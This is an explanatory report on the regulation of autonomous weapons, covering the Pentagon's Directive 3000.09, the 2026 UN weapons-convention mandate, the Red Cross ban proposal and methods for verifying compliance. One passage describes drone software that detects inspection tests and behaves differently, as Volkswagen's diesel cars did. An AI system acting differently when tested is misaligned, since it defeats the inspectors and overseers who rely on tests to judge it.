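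## Rules on autonomous weapons and how compliance could be checked

A safety monitor enforces the limits its owner sets, and the owner can later loosen them. Rules that bind the owner have to come from a ministry, a parliament or a treaty. The United States has had such a rule for its own forces since 2012, and in November 2026 the members of a UN weapons convention gave themselves two years to draft an international one. It is much less clear how an outsider could check whether an army follows either rule.

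### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and the January 2023 text appears to be current. President Trump's order of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline for the update passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December. It must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, so lawmakers may hear of one before the public does.

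The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than banning autonomous weapons. A US government paper from 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term that can differ between weapons, types of war and even functions of the same weapon. Allied wording is no more specific. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites "appropriate human oversight" in Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO. Such flexible wording makes it hard to prove that anyone has broken the rules.

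Other duties in the directive are more specific:

- A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator.
- The display has to show operators which actions they must take and which the system will take.
- Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes to confirm that its critical safety features still work.
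- Lawyers have to review it against the law of war.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before full development and again before units receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research at the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. If the algorithm, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change enough, the weapon must go through the process again. The deputy defence secretary can waive these requirements in cases of urgent military need, but the Pentagon now has to notify Congress of each waiver.

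Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by hitting equipment
- supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels, again by hitting equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

These weapons must still meet the requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review. The directive doesn't cover cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that isn't a weapon system. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

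### Where the weapons in these cases would fall

The table assumes that US forces owned each system.

| System | Category | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with target lock | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Hornet whose crew may let it attack by itself | Has both modes | Yes |
| Drone sent to find a propane tank, or to search an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Patriot in automatic mode, guarding a base | Supervised defence | No |
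| Learning jammer | Non-lethal, non-kinetic | No |
| Maven | Usually treated as not a weapon | No, and the other duties don't apply either |

The directive classes target lock as semi-autonomous because it lists terminal guidance towards a selected target as a semi-autonomous function, whether the drone flies alone for 12 seconds or for 80. The requirement to stay within the intended area is harder to meet. A drone that has lost its link can't receive instructions from its operator, and if it followed a locked truck out of that area, it would arguably fail this requirement. Because it counts as semi-autonomous, however, no senior official would have to review it before units received it.

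The Hornet shows how the directive's definitions can overlap. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can attack by itself, but whose crew always picks the target, fits both definitions. The directive's flow chart classifies such a drone by its intended use and exempts it from senior approval. Commanders then need permission to use it autonomously, so its category depends on an order and perhaps a software setting.

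The Pentagon's directive is clearer about drones that search by themselves than its critics suggest. It rules out general types, such as a model of tank, so an operator who tells a drone to look for propane tanks has not selected a target. Just Security objects that the Pentagon has not explained how narrow a "specific target group" must be, which is a fair criticism when a formation scatters.

Jammers do not need senior approval, however much they decide for themselves, but the testing requirement is hard to apply to them. The Congressional Research Service interprets it as requiring new tests whenever a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. A jammer that updates its estimates after every exchange with a radar would always need another test. Testers would have to approve a range within which it may learn, or test the learning process itself, as Haigh proposes.

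CSIS wants to extend the definition to any software that can select targets and direct weapons at them. Even then, Maven as US forces used it in Iran would count only as semi-autonomous, because people approved each target. The change would still be useful, because the duty to make clear who does what is meant to prevent the kind of misunderstanding that left some staff relying on Maven to flag stale records.

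Congress may tighten the rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. Taken literally, the supervision requirement would rule out a drone that hunts for targets without a radio link. But the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and Congress may drop any of these provisions from the final law.

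### Two years to draft an international text

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed that a group of government experts should develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

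The conference chair had proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Some countries rejected the word "negotiate", so the text uses "elaborate" instead. According to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *Banner Brief*, which compared several news agencies' reports, the United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument, while Russia, the other main opponent, raised so many procedural objections that the organisers cancelled some formal sessions. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians were filibustering while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. The United States thus kept a binding treaty off the agenda for now but accepted a shorter schedule than it wanted.

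Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, 163 states had backed a broader UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. France and Germany preferred a non-binding text according to one report, but another lists them among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable towards binding rules.

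The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Setting a deadline for a text goes further than the previous 13 years of discussion had. But Russia or the United States can block the result in 2028 as easily as they could have blocked a stronger mandate in 2026. Countries that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, although the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

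### Ban some weapons and limit the rest

Under the leading proposal, which the International Committee of the Red Cross has promoted since 2021, states would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and those that directly target people. They would restrict all others, for example by limiting what the weapons may attack, for how long and over what area, and by requiring that a person be able to step in.

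The Red Cross contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. Whoever launches a self-targeting drone doesn't know exactly what it will hit or when, and so can't properly judge who else might be there. Software may also fail to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Georgia Hinds, a lawyer at the organisation, also objects on ethical grounds to letting an algorithm determine who lives and dies. That objection would apply even if the software made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

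The proposal would make Ukraine's reported trial near Chasiv Yar illegal, because the drones targeted soldiers. It would allow interceptors that attack only Shaheds, within limits. Its ban on targeting people might not cover the Zaporizhzhia drone, because the software apparently searched for propane tanks, although the law of war already forbids attacks on civilian objects with any weapon. The drafters would also have to decide whether to allow a drone that attacks trucks, since it kills drivers without "targeting" them.

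Opponents of a ban argue that the existing law of war is sufficient and that good guidance can spare civilians. A Small Wars Journal article adds that adversaries may ignore or evade a ban, and calls for Washington to push for international standards on testing and accountability instead. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. He also expects any country facing an existential threat to use whatever it has.

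If Hoskins is right that operators often defer to the machine, a rule that a person must approve each strike will prevent fewer errors than its supporters hope. The strike on the school in Minab supports this concern. Deference is a weaker objection to banning drones that hunt people without human supervision, because an operator who often defers can still sometimes refuse.

The objection about survival is more serious. A ban on self-targeting drones most hurts the army whose radio links the enemy jams most effectively. That army would be most tempted to break the ban, and would have some reason to think its enemy was already breaking it.

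The proposed ban on weapons that target people looks easier to write into law than the proposed ban on "unpredictable" weapons, because it depends on the type of target a weapon is designed to find. Whether a weapon is unpredictable depends on its error rate, which states would have to measure under an agreed amount of jamming. They would argue over both the error rate and the amount of jamming.

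### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

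Even if Bessent's account is accurate, "involved" is a very loose standard, since people were involved in the Minab strike at every stage and people launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia. By contrast, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written account. That statement was also short and unverifiable, but it gave diplomats a text to quote.

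After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These earlier measures may prove more useful. If an unmanned American boat rammed a Chinese ship because of a software fault, Washington could use the channel to explain before Beijing responded.

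### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads. Between visits, both countries monitored the silos by satellite. This worked because missiles are large, take a long time to build and do not change function after an inspection.

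Inspectors can learn a lot by visiting a sample of sites. Suppose a country has 100 sites and hides forbidden missiles at ten of them. An inspector who visits ten sites at random has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. A second round of visits raises the odds further, because the missiles are hard to move without someone noticing.

Suppose an inspector checks ten of an army's 100 drones on Monday and correctly finds that all ten need an operator's confirmation before they attack. That night the army sends out an update that removes the confirmation step. All 100 drones are now autonomous but look the same as before, and the inspector's finding is out of date within hours.

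Warning time also shrinks. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* points out that battleships and nuclear submarines took years to build, so rivals could see a change in power coming. A few programmers in an ordinary office building can now cause such a change. A country that discovers a new missile silo has time to protest or respond, but it may not learn about a software update until it is attacked.

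Reading a weapon's code would help inspectors check compliance, but no army will allow it. The code would reveal which frequencies a drone uses, what its software can't recognise and how much jamming it withstands, and an enemy who knew that could defeat the whole fleet. An honest army has as much reason to refuse as one that cheats, so a refusal isn't evidence of cheating. Trained models are also hard to inspect, because even their developers can't tell from the numbers inside a model what it will attack.

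### What each kind of check would prove

The most direct approach is to record what people ordered. Each time an operator marks or confirms a target, the control station could store the time, the picture and the command. It would also compute a fingerprint of the record, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. If each record includes the previous fingerprint, nobody can delete one from the middle without being detected. The army would keep the records secret and send only the latest fingerprint to a neutral body each day. After a disputed strike, the army would open the records for that strike, and the fingerprints would show whether anyone had changed them since.

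A sealed log would work rather well for target lock, since the last human decision happens at the control station, where the record survives the loss of the drone. But the log proves only that a command arrived, and a script or an exhausted operator who has stopped looking can press "confirm". A state could also fly some drones without any log. Outside observers could counter that by asking for the records of strikes they had seen on video. If one strike in ten had no human command behind it, observers who requested records for 20 randomly chosen strikes would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one such strike, provided the state admitted that the drones were its own. The equipment would cost an honest state little. The main drawback would be keeping a permanent archive of its own mistakes, which spies might obtain.

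Investigators can examine wreckage, the main evidence in Zaporizhzhia, without the owner's permission. If the parts show that a drone had no way to receive commands, it cannot have had an operator in its final minutes. But if it had a working radio, nobody can tell from the parts whether anyone was using it. A state could therefore cheat by adding a cheap dummy antenna and encrypting the computer. The encryption would not reveal the cheating, since honest states also encrypt their computers to protect their secrets. Wreckage is also available only after an attack, and usually to the victim's government, which has an interest in the answer. Sending sealed samples to laboratories in several neutral countries, as chemical weapons inspectors do, would make the findings more credible.

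States could instead open their testing procedures to inspection. An army that follows the Pentagon's directive already produces test plans, legal reviews and training records. Inspectors could also ask for a demonstration in which they cut the radio link and watch whether the drone breaks off its attack. They would take a fingerprint of the software at the demonstration and later compare it with fingerprints from drones picked at random from a depot. A match would show that those drones carried the tested version when they were checked, without anyone having to reveal the code.

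The obvious way to cheat is to write software that recognises the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years, limiting their pollution only when they detected an emissions test. A drone could do the same by checking whether it was at the test range. Inspectors could respond by choosing the place and time of the test. For an honest state, the main burden would be repeating the demonstration after every software update, which for a drone updated weekly would mean 52 demonstrations a year. States might reduce this by keeping the part that handles human confirmation separate from the rest, so that only changes to that part require a new demonstration. They would then have to prove that the rest of the software can't bypass it.

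Range, payload and size are much easier to observe than autonomy, from satellites, at arms fairs and in wreckage. Limits on them would restrict how much damage an autonomous weapon could do and how far away. But they would not depend on whether a person or software chose the target, so they would have to apply to every drone above a certain size, including those with pilots. A state that complied would therefore give up weapons it uses lawfully. Cheating would also be fairly easy because range can be extended quickly, as Azov's soldiers did with the Hornet in one winter.

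Controls on chips look weakest, since restricted chips already end up in Russia's weapons. A state could also stockpile chips before the rules take effect or take them out of consumer products. Even a perfect count of the computers in a country's drones would not show whether the drones pick their own targets, because the same module can also match the ground to a map, which is legal. The controls would barely affect countries that make their own chips, but students and makers of farm robots would have to apply for licences.

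The best way to check compliance is probably to keep sealed logs and compare them with wreckage. A state would have trouble explaining a strike if it could not produce a human command for it and the wreck had no receiver. This would not catch a careful cheat, but it could catch a practice used across an army, because hundreds of strikes would leave many chances for a mismatch. An army at war would have to agree to keep the logs, and none of the major drone powers has offered to.

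### Rules without inspectors

Some arms rules have no inspectors. For example, the convention that hosts the Geneva talks has banned blinding laser weapons since the 1990s, and armies have largely kept to the ban. Supporters of this approach say that national reviews of new weapons, training, and the threat of punishment make soldiers follow the rules. Unlike foreign inspectors, national reviewers can also read the weapons' code.

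Blinding lasers were never very useful, however, whereas self-targeting drones solve a problem that armies face every day. National reviews also depend on how seriously a government takes them, and there is recent evidence on that from the United States. In October the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, published a survey of officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

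- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after units received it.

Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, some projects were at an early stage, and the sample was small, at ten projects. But the principles come from a memo and are not binding, and the office that teaches them had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The Pentagon's test office has also faced cuts, and the 2027 budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds.

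Legal reviews of weapons are also getting faster. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, described in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, directs lawyers to finish most reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials who refuse a request must explain why in writing, but the announcement doesn't mention a similar requirement for those who approve one. Speed makes sense for weapons that shoot down unmanned aircraft over a base, but the same practices would be more dangerous for a drone that hunts vehicles.

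Punishment requires someone to establish what happened. That has been slow even for the Minab strike, which left satellite images and a long paper trail. A drone that selects its own target leaves much less evidence. Domestic rules would gain most from measures that make facts available, such as the Senate's proposed target records and incident collection. Human Rights Watch has similarly asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers.

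These rules are still worth having, because they help an army that wants to avoid killing civilians or its own pilots, whatever its enemies do. They can't reassure the enemy, who has to take the reviews on trust, and they wouldn't restrain commanders who send drones to attack working petrol stations.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The US is moving towards using many more of these weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply robotic systems for all the armed services. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

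*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The deadlines Vincent lists concern career paths, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, and none concerns testing or human control.

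The command, AUTOWARCOM, does not exist yet. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special purchasing powers may need new legislation. Support in Congress looked shaky in December, according to the headline of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The memo allows for weak support in Congress and notes that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

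A similar command in the Senate's draft would also have authority over operational testing. An organisation created to field drones quickly would then help decide whether they were ready. The Pentagon's independent test office exists to avoid this conflict of interest, and the same draft relies on that office to check that autonomous weapons work against a real enemy.

On 1 October the Army's acting secretary, without waiting for the command, ordered faster delivery of autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year. That year ends in September 2028, about two months before the experts in Geneva are due to finish their text.
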